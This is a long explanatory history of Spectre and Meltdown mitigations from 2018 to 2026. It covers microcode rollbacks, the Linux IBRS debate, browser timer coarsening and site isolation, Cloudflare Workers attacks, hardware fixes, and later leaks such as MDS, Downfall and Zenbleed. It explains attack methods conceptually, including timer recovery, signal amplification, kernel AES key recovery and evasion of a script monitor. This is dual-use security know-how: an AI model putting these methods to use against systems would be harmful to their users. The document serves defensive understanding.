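On 22 January, Intel said it had found the cause of the reboot problems on Haswell and Broadwell processors. It asked computer makers, cloud providers and users to stop installing the current microcode, according to the statement quoted by Firmware Security (2018). *Intel Indenfies Cause of Reboot Issues* (Nestor, 2018) reports that the advice was to go back to the previous year's microcode. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, had already withdrawn its updates, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Torvalds is Not Happy with Intel's Patch, Calls it Garbage*.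 Users could not get corrected microcode immediately because computer makers had to test it first (MCPmag, *Intel Roots Out Cause of Reboot Problems After Meltdown Patch*, 2018).

Going back to the old microcode removed IBRS, IBPB and STIBP but did not affect the defences against Meltdown and variant 1. This was a bigger problem for Windows, which relied on IBRS, than for Linux, whose retpolines still protected the kernel, but Intel notes that on some processors retpolines need updated microcode to make return prediction fully reliable.

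Linux developers also listed faulty microcode versions so that the kernel would refuse to use the new controls on them. They didn't know whether one of those controls, IBPB, was safe on these versions, so for a time they blocked all of the controls. Woodhouse (2018), in *[PATCH 1/2] x86/speculation*, was correcting the list again on 12 February. Four days earlier, Intel's *microcode revision guidance* (2018) still recommended the old microcode for products without a finished replacement.

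### Torvalds and the IBRS patches

On 20 January, Ahmed (2018) posted *Speculation Control feature support*, a set of Linux patches by developers from several companies, including Intel and Amazon. The patches added the Indirect Branch Prediction Barrier (IBPB) and, on Skylake processors, switched on Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS) at each entry to the kernel. The next day, Torvalds (2018) called the patches "garbage" in a reply on the mailing list.

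Torvalds complained that the patches wrote to a slow control register on every entry to the kernel, although retpolines already protected the kernel with less loss of speed. He objected even more to Intel's plans for future processors. Intel had defined a flag to mark new processors that no longer had the Meltdown fault, but the equivalent flag for variant 2 meant only that the operating system could switch on a permanent form of IBRS. Torvalds inferred that Intel did not intend to fix variant 2, and that it wanted the protection off by default so that its benchmark results would look better. The flags also did not show how slow IBRS would be, so a kernel would still have to check which processor it was running on.

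Woodhouse replied that the alternative might have been a "two-decade product recall". He thought IBRS was just about tolerable on existing processors, as long as the next generation did not need it. He also found the new flag's design odd.

Torvalds and Woodhouse largely agreed about speed, since Woodhouse called retpolines a "massive performance win". Their more serious disagreement was over Skylake, where Torvalds's claim that retpolines already protected the kernel was incomplete. Woodhouse said that IBRS slowed Skylake much less than older processors. He wanted a proper analysis before giving it up, having seen only "hand-wavy" arguments that Skylake would be safe without it.

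Linux dropped IBRS for the kernel anyway. On 23 January, Woodhouse summarised the plan as "screw Skylake", meaning Linux would treat it like any other processor apart from some extra filling of the return buffer. Six days later, Arjan van de Ven of Intel wrote that the aim was to make retpolines safe everywhere and never use IBRS. The developers accepted a known gap without measuring how dangerous it was. Woodhouse's caution proved justified in 2022, when the Retbleed attack exploited that gap and Linux adopted IBRS on Skylake after all, as Ubuntu documents.

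### Retpolines in the cloud

Google first considered disabling the vulnerable processor features across its cloud. In a statement quoted by ITPro Today, it said disabling them slowed many applications considerably and made performance inconsistent, because one application could affect the speed of another on the same core. Retpolines let Google leave those features on.

Cloud providers also had to consider which operating systems their customers ran. Windows and Red Hat's version of Linux used IBRS, so Woodhouse wanted Linux hosts to make it available to virtual machines even if the hosts didn't use it themselves.

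Moving virtual machines between computers caused another difficulty, because a kernel chooses its defences when it starts. If a provider moved a running virtual machine from a Broadwell computer to a Skylake one, the kernel would lack any extra protection that Skylake needed. Jim Mattson, a Google engineer, told the other developers that such a move was "pretty much a certainty" on Google's cloud. Intel later defined a flag that a host can set to signal to a virtual machine that it may run on a processor with Skylake's return behaviour.

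### Processors left without updates

In March 2018, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the company had released microcode updates for all its products from the previous five years. Many older processors were still in use, and on 2 April Intel stopped work on updates for some of them, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Intel Spectre Patch Rollout* (2018). HEXUS repeats a count of more than 230 such processor models in ten families.

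Nearly all the processors that Intel left without new microcode dated from 2007 to 2011, according to AIwire's *Intel Reverses Course on Patching Older Chips for Spectre/Meltdown* (2018). The exception was SoFIA, a line of Atom chips that Intel had cancelled in 2016. Intel found variant 2 too difficult to fix in microcode on some of the processors. It also said that little commercial system software still supported them, and that customers used most of them in closed systems, where an attack was less likely. Owners who ran Linux could still install a kernel with retpolines, but without new microcode they had no IBPB to protect ordinary programs from one another.

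## Web browsers, timers and site isolation, 2018 to 2026

Retpolines and new microcode mainly stopped one program from manipulating branch prediction in another program or the kernel. They did little for web browsers, where a malicious page's code and a victim's data could be in the same process, so the page needed only variant 1, the bounds-check attack.

### Strangers' code in a shared process

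A browser runs the JavaScript in web pages, whoever wrote it. Its JavaScript engine translates each script into processor instructions and adds safety checks, such as whether an array index is in range or an object has the expected type. Without these checks, a script could read any memory in its process. WebKit, the project that develops Safari's engine, explained in January 2018 that the checks are branches, so Spectre can bypass them.

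Browsers already divided their work between a privileged process and several renderer processes, which displayed pages and had few rights. This protected the computer from malicious pages, but it didn't protect websites from one another, because one renderer could hold several sites. An attacker could choose which site to target by embedding it in a frame on a malicious page. If the user was logged in to that site, their private data could then load into the same process as the attacker's page.

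### Coarser clocks

A Spectre attack on a browser has to distinguish a cached read from a read of main memory, a difference of roughly 80 nanoseconds. After the January 2018 disclosure, browser makers made that difference harder to measure. Mozilla's *Mitigations landing for new class of timing attack* (2018) announced that Firefox's clock would advance in steps of 20 microseconds, about 250 times the difference. *Mitigating speculative execution side-channel attacks in Microsoft Edge and Internet Explorer* (Hazen, 2018) described a change from 5-microsecond to 20-microsecond steps in Microsoft's browsers, with up to 20 microseconds of added random variation, called jitter. WebKit chose steps of one millisecond.

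Browser makers also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that lets threads share memory. The first JavaScript attack had used it to make a clock based on a counter. Firefox, Edge and Safari disabled it within days, and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, did so on 5 January.

Mozilla called its changes a "partial, short-term" measure, and published research already supported that description. Browser makers had tried coarser clocks a few years earlier, after researchers demonstrated a cache attack in JavaScript. Firefox's clock had been accurate to a nanosecond. Most browsers moved to 5 microseconds, and the privacy-focused Tor browser to 100 milliseconds. In 2017, Schwarz, Maurice and colleagues showed in *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them* how a script could recover the lost precision.

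One of their methods, interpolation, uses the moment when a coarse clock advances. Suppose the clock advances every 5 microseconds, and the script has found that it can count to 10 between two ticks. It waits for a tick, runs the operation it wants to time, and then counts until the next tick. If it reaches 6, the operation finished 3 microseconds before the tick and therefore took 2 microseconds. Interpolation gave a resolution of 500 nanoseconds in Firefox and Chrome. A related method only determines which of two operations is slower. It adds just enough extra work that the slower one finishes after a tick and the faster one before it. This method could distinguish differences of 2 to 15 nanoseconds.

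Scripts can also build their own clocks. In the Tor browser, two threads exchanging messages produced a clock with a resolution of 15 microseconds, more than 6,000 times finer than the browser's official clock. A counter in SharedArrayBuffer, then experimental, reached a resolution of 2 nanoseconds.

Jitter works against interpolation because it makes the ticks irregular. But Schwarz and colleagues also tested Fuzzyfox, a version of Firefox that blurred its official clock and the substitutes its developers knew about. They still found several clocks much finer than the intended 100 milliseconds. A browser maker would have to find and blur every possible clock. *Hacky Racers* (2022) later made this look hopeless by building fine timers from the processor's ability to run several instructions at once. These timers need neither threads nor shared memory, so a browser has no feature to disable.

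### Making the signal larger

An attacker can also keep using the coarse clock and make the timing difference large enough for it to measure. Google engineers who worked on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, analysed this approach in *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019). Their example is a read that takes 3 cycles from the nearest cache and 12 from the next one. At three billion cycles a second, the difference is 3 nanoseconds, far too small for a clock that advances every 1,000 nanoseconds. But if a script repeats the leak and the read 334 times, the differences add up to 1,002 nanoseconds, which the clock can detect in a single measurement.

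If each repetition adds a timing difference *δ* and the clock's error never exceeds *B*, the attacker needs somewhat more than *B*/*δ* repetitions. A clock 50 times coarser therefore makes the attack about 50 times slower but does not stop it.

Mcilroy and colleagues considered two possible exceptions to this argument. A processor could stop using an optimisation after a certain number of repetitions, but it would then save only a fixed amount of time, which hardly matters in a long program. It could also cancel out the time saved by waiting, but that would defeat the purpose of optimising. Their proof concerns a simplified model of a processor, but experiments support its conclusion. In *Overcoming (some) Spectre browser mitigations*, Hadad and Afek (2018) distinguished cached from uncached data in Chromium despite its coarse, jittered clock, though the attack became much slower. The V8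 team's own JavaScript attack read more than 10 bytes a second with a low-resolution clock, so it could read a 300-byte login cookie in at most half a minute. A C++ version using the processor's cycle counter read over a kilobyte a second.

### Why the V8 team gave up on software defences

The V8 team also tried to stop scripts from reading forbidden data in the first place. It measured the slowdown on Octane, a set of JavaScript test programs:

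| Defence | Effect on Octane |
|---|---|
| A barrier instruction at every branch | 2.8 times slower |
| A retpoline for every indirect jump | 1.52 times slower |
| Masking after every kind of safety check | 19% slower |
| Masking of array indexes only | 10% slower |

Index masking, the defence with the lowest overhead, left gaps. Hadad and Afek described how to bypass it by making the processor mispredict an object's type. The attacker calls a function millions of times with a large object that has 53 fields, then once with a small object. The processor predicts another large object and transiently reads where the 53rd field would be, beyond the end of the small object. WebKit's masks also rounded an array's length up to a power of two, so a script could still read a little past the end of many arrays.

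Compiler optimisations could remove even a correct defence. Masking never changes a program's result on the right path, so an optimising compiler can treat it as redundant. A V8 engineer once added an optimisation that unintentionally removed the Spectre protections inserted by another part of the compiler.

The team could think of no workable defence against Spectre-STL, in which a read returns an old value because it runs before an earlier write finishes. The compiler reuses memory slots, so a slot may first hold an integer chosen by the attacker and later a pointer (an address). If the processor reads the slot too early, it uses the attacker's integer as an address. Preventing this for one kind of slot would have required redesigning much of the compiler, and the browser's millions of lines of C++ would have needed protection too.

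Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that, on most current processors, a script could build a "universal read gadget", a procedure that returns any chosen bit of its process's memory. Programming-language protections within a process could then no longer keep any data there secret. This claim is broader than their proof about clocks. It is based on the attacks they built and the lack of any known complete defence, so it doesn't rule out better hardware protection within a process. For Chrome, they decided to rely on the boundary between processes.

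### One process per site

Chrome's developers were already building that boundary because attackers often find bugs that let them take over a renderer, and Google wanted to limit what they could then steal. According to *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019), the work took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code. As with KAISER and Meltdown, a defence against one problem was nearly ready when a worse one appeared. In July 2018, Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* announced that Chrome 67 had turned on site isolation for desktop users.

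With site isolation, a renderer process may hold pages from only one site. A site is the protocol plus the registered domain, so a page at https://bar.foo.example.com:8000 belongs to the site https://example.com. Separating pages by full hostname and port would have been safer, but up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets pages on different subdomains act as if they had the same address. Pages from different subdomains of example.com can therefore still share a process. If a page and its four embedded frames all come from different sites, they now need five processes instead of one.

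Separate processes alone do not protect a site's data, because a page may legitimately request files from other sites. An attacker's page could request a victim's account data as if it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the data would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome addresses this with cross-origin read blocking, which inspects responses before they reach the renderer and withholds those from other sites that contain HTML, XML or JSON (a common data format).

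The filter can't rely on a file's label alone, since many websites label their JavaScript as HTML. Blocking by label would have stopped 20% of responses. Chrome also checks the beginning of the file, which reduced the figure to less than 1%. If the check is inconclusive, Chrome lets the file through. Images, scripts and video from other sites still enter the process, unless those sites send a header (an instruction accompanying the file) that forbids it.

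### The cost in memory

Reis and colleagues compared two equal-sized groups of Chrome users on Windows, one with site isolation and one without, over two weeks in October 2018. With site isolation, the median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each process used less memory, so total memory use rose by only 9 to 13%. The median user's total rose from 610 to 685 megabytes. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content, although going back to an earlier page could take 28% longer.

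Tests of single pages gave much higher figures than the field measurements. One gaming site needed ten processes and used 89% more memory. The field measurements better reflect normal use, because people usually have several tabs open and Chrome can place frames from the same site in one process.

Phones have less memory to spare than desktop computers. In 2019, according to Computerworld, Chrome on Android isolated only sites where users logged in with a password, and only on devices with at least two gigabytes of memory.

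### Firefox, Safari and the return of precise clocks

Mozilla also decided to isolate sites from one another, but took longer than Google to do it. The Hacker News (2021) reports that Mozilla started work on its version, Project Fission, in April 2018 and began rolling it out in May 2021. Until then, Firefox had spread all open sites across eight content processes.

Where site isolation was on, Chrome restored SharedArrayBuffer and precise clocks and removed the compiler defences. Browsers later made SharedArrayBuffer depend on two headers that a website sends with its page. Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy cuts the page's connection to windows from other sites. Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy makes the browser refuse files from other sites unless those sites allow it to load them. A page sent with both headers should have little in its process worth stealing, so the browser can let it measure time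 more precisely.

Safari's developers were more cautious. In a mailing-list discussion in March 2021, they refused to change WebKit's clock from 1 millisecond to 100 microseconds (WebKit, 2021). They said their own research had found the finer setting too precise to be safe against Spectre, but gave no details. Caution was also warranted because site isolation does not stop every timing attack. The 2021 review *SoK: In Search of Lost Time* found that the move away from coarse clocks had made other attacks on the processor's caches practical again, at higher speeds.

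### Attacks on the new defences

Researchers have continued to test browsers, and *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the results. In 2021, Stephen Röttger and Artur Janc published leaky.page, a demonstration that used variant 1 to read memory far beyond the end of a JavaScript array. Its main advance was a better amplifier, which turns one transient read into a long series of slow reads. When a small group of cache lines is full, the processor uses a simple rule to choose which line to remove. A script can read lines in an order that makes the processor keep removing the ones the script needs next, but only if the secret caused the transient read to load a certain line into the group first. The slow reads add up to a timing difference of about 400 microseconds.

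Spook.js targeted Chrome with site isolation switched on. It used type confusion to read from any address in its own process, and Chrome lets pages from one registered domain share a process. The attack also had to push chosen data out of the cache. The test on AMD processors assumed that this step worked perfectly and used the flush instruction, which JavaScript does not have, so it did not show that a web page could carry out the whole attack.

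In Firefox, a 2022 attack exploited wrong predictions of function returns to steal login tokens from web applications. On Apple devices, iLeakage (2023) also used type confusion and needed no timer, so limiting clocks to one-millisecond resolution didn't stop it. SLAP and FLOP (2025) exploited newer predictors in Apple's M2 and M3 chips. These predictors guess the address that a load will use or the value it will return. Both attacks read sensitive data from Safari or Chrome. Defences that guard only branches don't cover these predictions or Spectre-STL.

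### Cloudflare's different choice

Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' scripts on servers around the world, kept thousands of customers in one process because separate processes start more slowly and switching between them takes time. Cloudflare instead relied on V8's checks and made timing difficult by giving scripts no threads or shared memory and a clock that advanced only when they communicated with the outside. It also monitored scripts for the unusual patterns of wrong branch predictions that an attack produces, and moved suspicious ones to their own processes.

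An earlier attack on this design had managed 120 bits an hour. Schwarzl and colleagues, some of whom work at Cloudflare, raised this to as many as 12 bits a second on the company's production servers:

1. The attacking script opened a connection to a second program, which noted the time whenever it received a message. The most accurate version ran in a container on the same machine. A server 1,200 kilometres away also had a typical resolution of well under a millisecond.
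2. The script used the leaky.page amplifier. Interruptions by the operating system limit that method to about 400 microseconds, so the script repeated the whole leak, typically 25 times, until the difference exceeded the noise of the connection.
3. It ran as a Durable Object, a kind of script that Cloudflare keeps alive as long as messages arrive. One ran for more than 20 hours. The monitor moved scripts only after they had finished, so it never moved this one.
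4. The constant messages also made the script execute much more ordinary code. The monitor compared wrong predictions with a measure of such activity, and the ratio stayed below its alarm threshold.

The researchers stole a login token from a victim script they set up themselves. At 12 bits a second, reading a 200-character token takes a little over two minutes, compared with more than 13 hours at the earlier rate. About 99.2% of the bits were right, which would leave some 13 errors in such a token, so an attacker would have to reread parts of it. The researchers also chose good conditions, placing both scripts on a particular machine and working at night, when its processors were 10 to 25% busy. The attack succeeded less often when the machine was busier.

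Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. It improved the monitor and adopted V8's sandbox, which replaces full memory addresses with offsets inside a limited region. The sandbox stopped the type confusion used in the attack, though some kinds of object still contain full addresses.

Cloudflare also began using memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels areas of memory and blocks access by code without the matching key. About 12 keys are available for thousands of customers, so if Cloudflare assigned them at random, an attacking script would have the same key as its victim about one time in 12. Cloudflare instead rotates the keys so that sandboxes within 32 gigabytes of each other in memory never share one. The sandbox keeps a script's addresses within its own region.

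Schwarzl and colleagues consider this kind of hardware protection the most effective defence for a shared process. It still depends on the processor enforcing the key before passing data to transient instructions. Reis and colleagues list a Meltdown variant that targets these keys, and they expected separate processes to stop it.

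## Processors with built-in fixes, and the data leaks that followed

Site isolation, KPTI and retpolines protect chips that still have the original faults. Intel, AMD and Arm also changed their new designs, and the first repaired processors appeared about 15 months after Horn's report. Those chips were immune to Meltdown, but within a year researchers were reading secret data from some of them through internal buffers that the repair didn't cover.

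### The first repaired chips

Intel announced its redesign on 15 March 2018 (TechPowerUp, *Hardware-based Protection Coming to Data Center and PC Products Later this Year*, 2018). In a statement reproduced in Dumas's *Intel aims to battle cyber security risks at a silicon level* (2018), Krzanich promised "protective walls" between programs and between privilege levels. These walls would protect against variant 2 and Meltdown, while software would continue to handle variant 1. He expected the first chips in the second half of 2018.

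| Date | Months since Horn's report | Event | Closed or restricted in hardware | Still needs software or microcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 0 | Horn reports Spectre | | |
| March 2018 | 9 | Intel announces redesigned chips | | |
| August 2018 | 15 | Intel Whiskey Lake (laptops) | Meltdown, Foreshadow | Variants 1 and 2, Spectre-STL |
| September 2018 | 15 | Arm publishes version 8.5 of its architecture | Rules against Meltdown and cross-program variant 2 | Variant 1, Spectre-STL |
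| October 2018 | 16 | Intel Coffee Lake Refresh (desktops) | Meltdown, Foreshadow | Variants 1 and 2, Spectre-STL |
| April 2019 | 22 | Intel Cascade Lake (servers) | Meltdown, Foreshadow; variant 2 in part | Variant 1; switching on the variant 2 control |
| July 2019 | 25 | AMD Zen 2 | Controls for variant 2 and Spectre-STL | Variant 1; switching on the controls |
| August 2019 | 26 | Intel Ice Lake (laptops) | Meltdown, Foreshadow; variant 2 in part | Variant 1; switching on the variant 2 control |

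Intel delivered only part of its plan in 2018. Shilov (2018), in *Intel's New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors*, lists which fixes each chip had that October. Whiskey Lake and Coffee Lake Refresh blocked Meltdown and Foreshadow, a related leak described below, in hardware, but still depended on firmware and the operating system for variant 2. Intel announced the Xeon W-3175X at the same event as Coffee Lake Refresh, but it had no hardware fixes because it used the older Skylake silicon.

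A chip's name doesn't always show which fixes it has. Intel (2025) lists two revisions of Whiskey Lake. The earlier one needs microcode and software fixes for variant 2 and the buffer leaks that researchers disclosed in 2019. The later revision has hardware support against variant 2 and is immune to the main buffer leaks. A buyer would have to look up the stepping, the manufacturer's revision number for the silicon, to tell them apart.

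AMD did not need to fix Meltdown, because its processors did not pass the forbidden data to later instructions. Arm designs cores that other companies build into their chips, so it changed the rules those cores must follow. Under version 8.5 of those rules, a core must not let transient instructions use forbidden data to form an address, and one program's branch history must not steer another program in a way an attacker can control. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* reports that Arm appears to be the only large vendor to have formally proved some generations of its hardware free of Meltdown.

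No manufacturer has a general hardware fix for variant 1, which relies on ordinary predictions inside the victim's own code. Intel's table lists software as the only fix for every processor it covers, from Haswell servers of 2014 to Sapphire Rapids servers of 2023.

### Enhanced IBRS

Cascade Lake introduced the permanent form of IBRS that Torvalds complained about in January 2018, now called enhanced IBRS, or eIBRS. The kernel switches it on once at startup instead of every time it is entered. The processor then tracks the privilege level at which it learned each prediction, and doesn't use predictions learned from a user program for the kernel's indirect branches. The same applies between a virtual machine and its host.

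Linux can therefore use ordinary indirect branches on these chips instead of retpolines. But the operating system has to switch eIBRS on, so Intel (2024) lists the remedy for variant 2 on Cascade Lake as hardware plus software. Like the original IBRS, eIBRS doesn't separate two programs from each other, so the kernel still needs IBPB. AMD added a similar control, automatic IBRS, with Zen 4 in 2022. Researchers have since found several ways around eIBRS.

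### How long old chips stay in use

A fix built into a new processor helps only people who buy that processor. A company that bought Skylake servers in early 2019, just before Cascade Lake came out, and kept them for six years would have needed the software defences until 2025.

Intel's current list of supported chips, *Affected Processors*, still includes Haswell server chips from 2014, although for some old products only customers with a special contract get updates. Intel warns that once it stops servicing a chip, it may remove the chip from the list and not evaluate whether new faults affect it. An old chip is therefore not necessarily safe just because a security notice doesn't list it.

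### Foreshadow

Researchers disclosed Foreshadow on 14 August 2018, and Intel calls the underlying flaw "L1 terminal fault". Like Meltdown, it relies on a check that the processor enforces too late, but it exploits a different bit in the page table entry, the "present" bit, which marks whether the page is in memory. If the bit is off, the processor should ignore the rest of the entry and raise an exception.

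Vulnerable Intel processors transiently continued with whatever physical address the entry contained. If the nearest data cache held data from that address, the processor passed it to later instructions. KPTI offered no protection, because the attacker no longer needed a valid mapping of the secret and could use an entry marked as absent.

This was most dangerous in the cloud. A customer who controlled a virtual machine's kernel also controlled its page tables, and could write any physical address into an absent entry, including one that belonged to the host or another customer. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) notes that Foreshadow also reached SGX enclaves, protected areas of memory that Intel designed to keep secrets even from the operating system.

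The repair had three parts. The kernel now makes the address in absent entries point to memory that doesn't exist. A host empties the nearest data cache before it runs a virtual machine, using a command that new microcode supplies. Microcode also protects the enclaves. Intel had enough warning to close the fault in Whiskey Lake, which it launched two weeks after the disclosure.

### Data in passing

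Meltdown and Foreshadow both read data from the cache. In May 2019, three groups of researchers published attacks called RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout, which read smaller buffers through which data passes on its way to or from the cache. Intel named the family microarchitectural data sampling (MDS). The leaking parts were:

- the store buffer, which holds values that the core has yet to write to the cache
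- the line fill buffers, which hold cache lines on their way into or out of the nearest cache
- the load ports, which bring values into the core.

Fallout attacks the store buffer, which has 56 entries on Skylake. The processor holds each write there while it continues executing the program. A later read from the same address must return the new value, so the processor compares the read's address with those of the waiting writes, starting with the lowest 12 bits, which give the position within a page. If these bits match and the read is going to fail anyway, the processor may skip the full comparison and transiently return the waiting value.

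Minkin and colleagues found this shortcut in an Intel patent. According to the patent, the full check "may be considered as a hit" when the physical address is invalid. Intel had published this behaviour, like the implicit caching described in its manuals, before anyone recognised it as a security problem.

The researchers' basic test writes 42 at position 7 of one page and then reads position 7 of a page that the program may not access. The read fails, but a Flush+Reload scan shows that transient instructions received 42. On a Core i9-9900K, a Coffee Lake Refresh chip with the Meltdown repair, page 42 in the scan took well under 100 cycles to read and the others took more than 200. The attacker never tries to read the secret's own address, so a stricter permission check on that address does not stop the attack.

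*Fallout* (Canella, Genkin and colleagues, 2019), the final version of the same study, used this to steal encryption keys from the Linux kernel. The kernel expands a 128-bit AES key into a series of subkeys and writes them to memory, and each write goes through the store buffer. After a five-minute search for the right position, the attack recovered the last two subkeys without errors within two minutes, for ten different keys. The main key can be calculated from these two subkeys. The attack recovered the kernel's last write 50 to 80% of the time if the kernel had made at least ten writes, but only 0.05% of the time if it had made one.

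RIDL and ZombieLoad give the attacker less control because they pick up whatever is passing through a buffer, so the attacker has to make the victim handle the secret repeatedly. In one demonstration, the RIDL team kept trying to log in, making the system read its password file each time. Their first version took 24 hours to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password. According to *MDS*, the website of the RIDL and Fallout teams, students later reduced this to 30 seconds and then to four seconds.

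The fix for these leaks is to overwrite the buffers. Intel documents that new microcode makes VERW, an old and rarely used instruction, also clear them, and the kernel runs it before returning to a user program. This can't protect two threads running on one core at the same time, because they share the buffers. The researchers therefore advised turning off hyper-threading, Intel's name for running two threads per core. TechSpot's *Another speculative execution exploit affects Intel Core CPUs* reports that Google turned it off by default in Chrome OS, while Intel didn't recommend doing so in general.

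### Whether the Meltdown repair made Fallout worse

Both versions of the Fallout study claim that Coffee Lake Refresh was more vulnerable than older chips because of its protection against Meltdown. This claim combines two effects.

Linux turns KPTI off on processors that don't need it, which leaves the whole kernel mapped into every program's address space. The researchers left the kernel mapped on all three chips in their test of kernel writes. That is the normal setting on Coffee Lake Refresh, but on the older Skylake and Kaby Lake chips it means disabling a defence that administrators had good reason to keep. With the kernel mapped, an attacker can also find the addresses of its loadable modules. Locating the kernel itself took 42 microseconds on the i9-9900K.

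The other effect is in the hardware. On Coffee Lake Refresh, the attack worked with two kinds of failed read inside a transaction, neither of which worked on the older chips. One was a read from an absent page whose page-table entry pointed to nonexistent memory. The software fix for Foreshadow leaves the entries of absent pages in this state.

So the new chip had more ways to trigger the leak, but it did not clearly leak more, because older chips already leaked through other kinds of failed read, such as one from an address outside the valid range. Minkin and colleagues could not inspect the design, and wrote only that the change was "possibly due to" the Meltdown circuits. The effect of switching off KPTI is better established.

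According to TechSpot, Intel said that its ninth-generation chips, which include Coffee Lake Refresh, were not affected. The i9-9900K results contradict this for at least some of these chips. Intel may have been referring to a later stepping, since it closed these leaks partway through the production of Whiskey Lake.

### Repairs that needed repair

The first defence against data sampling was incomplete. The RIDL team sent Intel several demonstration programs on 29 September 2018 and says Intel overlooked some of them. On 10 May 2019, four days before the planned disclosure, the team came across Intel's new microcode online, tested it and found that data still leaked. Intel asked the researchers to keep the remaining problems secret for another six months.

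The most serious of these was TSX asynchronous abort, which the ZombieLoad team had also found. When a transaction fails, its unfinished reads can pick up old data from the same buffers. The attack worked on Cascade Lake, which Intel had advertised as resistant to Meltdown, Foreshadow and data sampling. In some cases the buffer-clearing routine filled the buffers with old and possibly sensitive data.

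Two more variants followed in January 2020. One of them, called CacheOut, leaked data that the nearest cache was removing to make room. That data passed through the fill buffers after the kernel had cleared them. TechTarget quotes the conclusion of CacheOut's discoverers that overwriting buffers was not enough to stop this kind of attack completely.

The RIDL team blamed Intel for blocking each demonstration program instead of fixing the cause. This is one side of a dispute, but the evidence supports the complaint, because small changes to programs Intel already had kept producing new leaks for more than a year. Intel's Ice Lake processors then blocked most of these leaks in hardware.

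### Downfall, Zenbleed and AMD's later leaks

The Intel leaks of 2018 and 2019 did not affect AMD's processors, so AMD's designs seemed safer. From 2023 onward, researchers found that AMD's processors could also leak data, but from different internal stores.

| Leak | Made public | Where the data came from | Chips | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | Nearest data cache | Intel before Whiskey Lake | Microcode and operating system |
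| RIDL, ZombieLoad, Fallout | May 2019 | Store buffer, fill buffers, load ports | Intel, including some with the Meltdown fix | Microcode and VERW |
| Zenbleed | July 2023 | Vector register storage | AMD Zen 2 | Microcode |
| Downfall | August 2023 | Buffer used by the gather instruction | Intel from Skylake to Rocket Lake | Microcode |
| Transient scheduler attacks | July 2025 | Waiting writes, nearest data cache | AMD Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Microcode and VERW |
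| Floating-point divider sampling | April 2026 | Division circuit | AMD Zen and Zen+ | A setting in the operating system |

Daniel Moghimi of Google discovered Downfall, which exploits an instruction called gather. Gather collects values from scattered addresses into one vector register, which holds many numbers at once. To do this quickly, the processor uses a buffer that both threads of a core share. A transient gather could pass old contents of that buffer, including another program's encryption keys, to later instructions. Intel's microcode stops transient instructions from using the result of a gather.

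Zenbleed, found by Moghimi's colleague Tavis Ormandy, exploits how Zen 2 processors clear the upper halves of vector registers. Programs often clear these halves, and the processor does it by marking them as zero and releasing their storage for other use. If it did this on a wrongly predicted path, it later removes the mark, but by then the storage may hold another program's data. The attacker's program can read this data directly from its own register, without timing anything. Unlike Meltdown, Zenbleed violates the instruction set's rules for register contents, which makes it an ordinary erratum, though one with severe consequences for security.

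Transient scheduler attacks exploit a processor's wrong prediction of when a read will finish. The scheduler starts instructions that need a value just before the value is due. On AMD's Zen 3 and Zen 4, a read can appear complete when it isn't, so the waiting instructions briefly run on leftover data from an earlier write or from the cache. The processor then reruns them with the correct value, but the leftover data has already affected its timing. AMD's fix uses the same VERW instruction as Intel's.

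In floating-point divider sampling, a transient instruction reads data left in the division circuit by an earlier division. AMD (2026) rates its severity 2.0 out of 10 because kernels seldom use floating-point arithmetic and the leaked data is limited. *TREVEX* (2026) emphasises that even a malicious website can use the leak to read data across security boundaries, including from the operating system. Both can be true, because the attack crosses important boundaries but exposes little of value behind most of them. The operating system can prevent the leak by setting one bit in a control register. AMD reserved an identifier for the fault in July 2025 (AMD, *CVE-2025-54505*, 2026), so the fix took at least nine months to reach the public.

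### Searching by machine

People found most of these leaks by reading manuals and patents and trying out ideas. Automated tools generate huge numbers of short random programs and look for signs of a leak. Most leaking chips still compute correct answers, so their behavior must be compared with some other standard.

Microsoft's *Hunting speculative information leaks with Revizor* introduces one of the best-known tools. Revizor uses a model of what a program is allowed to reveal, which its developers call a contract:

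1. It generates a random program and many inputs.
2. It runs the program in the model and picks pairs of inputs that should leave identical traces.
3. It runs the same pairs on the real processor and records which cache lines change.
4. If the traces differ, the processor has revealed something that the contract doesn't allow.

Microsoft's researchers found the transient scheduler attacks with an extended version of Revizor. Ormandy found Zenbleed with a simpler comparison. He ran each random program twice, once normally and once with barriers that prevented speculation, and looked for differences in the final registers. Because Zenbleed produces wrong results, Nicely's method of comparing results worked on a modern processor.

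TREVEX searches for data that moves from one program or privilege level to another during transient execution, without needing a contract or knowledge of the instruction set. Its developers, who include Michael Schwarz of the Meltdown team, tested it on 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin. It found divider sampling, and it also found that Zhaoxin's chips share a known flaw that lets attackers inject floating-point values. *BETA* (2024) describes a tool that found eight new timing vulnerabilities in four x86 designs and reproduced 12 known ones.

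So far, the faults found with these tools have had long latent periods. AMD's EPYC 7001 servers, the oldest products on its list for divider sampling, came out in June 2017, almost nine years before the disclosure. The latent period was nearly five years for the scheduler attacks and four for Zenbleed. It was eight years for Downfall, which Moghimi found without such a tool. But latent periods are a poor measure of the tools, because a fault in a processor that has already been on sale for eight years can't have a short one, however quickly a new tool finds it. A better measure would be how many leaks researchers find in a new design during its first year, but there are too few cases to judge.

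To avoid a latent period, manufacturers have to search for vulnerabilities before they sell the chip. *Phantom Trails* shows that this is possible on a small scale, using a tool that tests BOOM, an open-source RISC-V processor, in simulation. Within 24 hours and without examples of earlier attacks, the tool found every known speculative vulnerability in the design, plus a new one in the circuit that predicts loops. A commercial core is far larger and slower to simulate, and only its manufacturer has the complete design.

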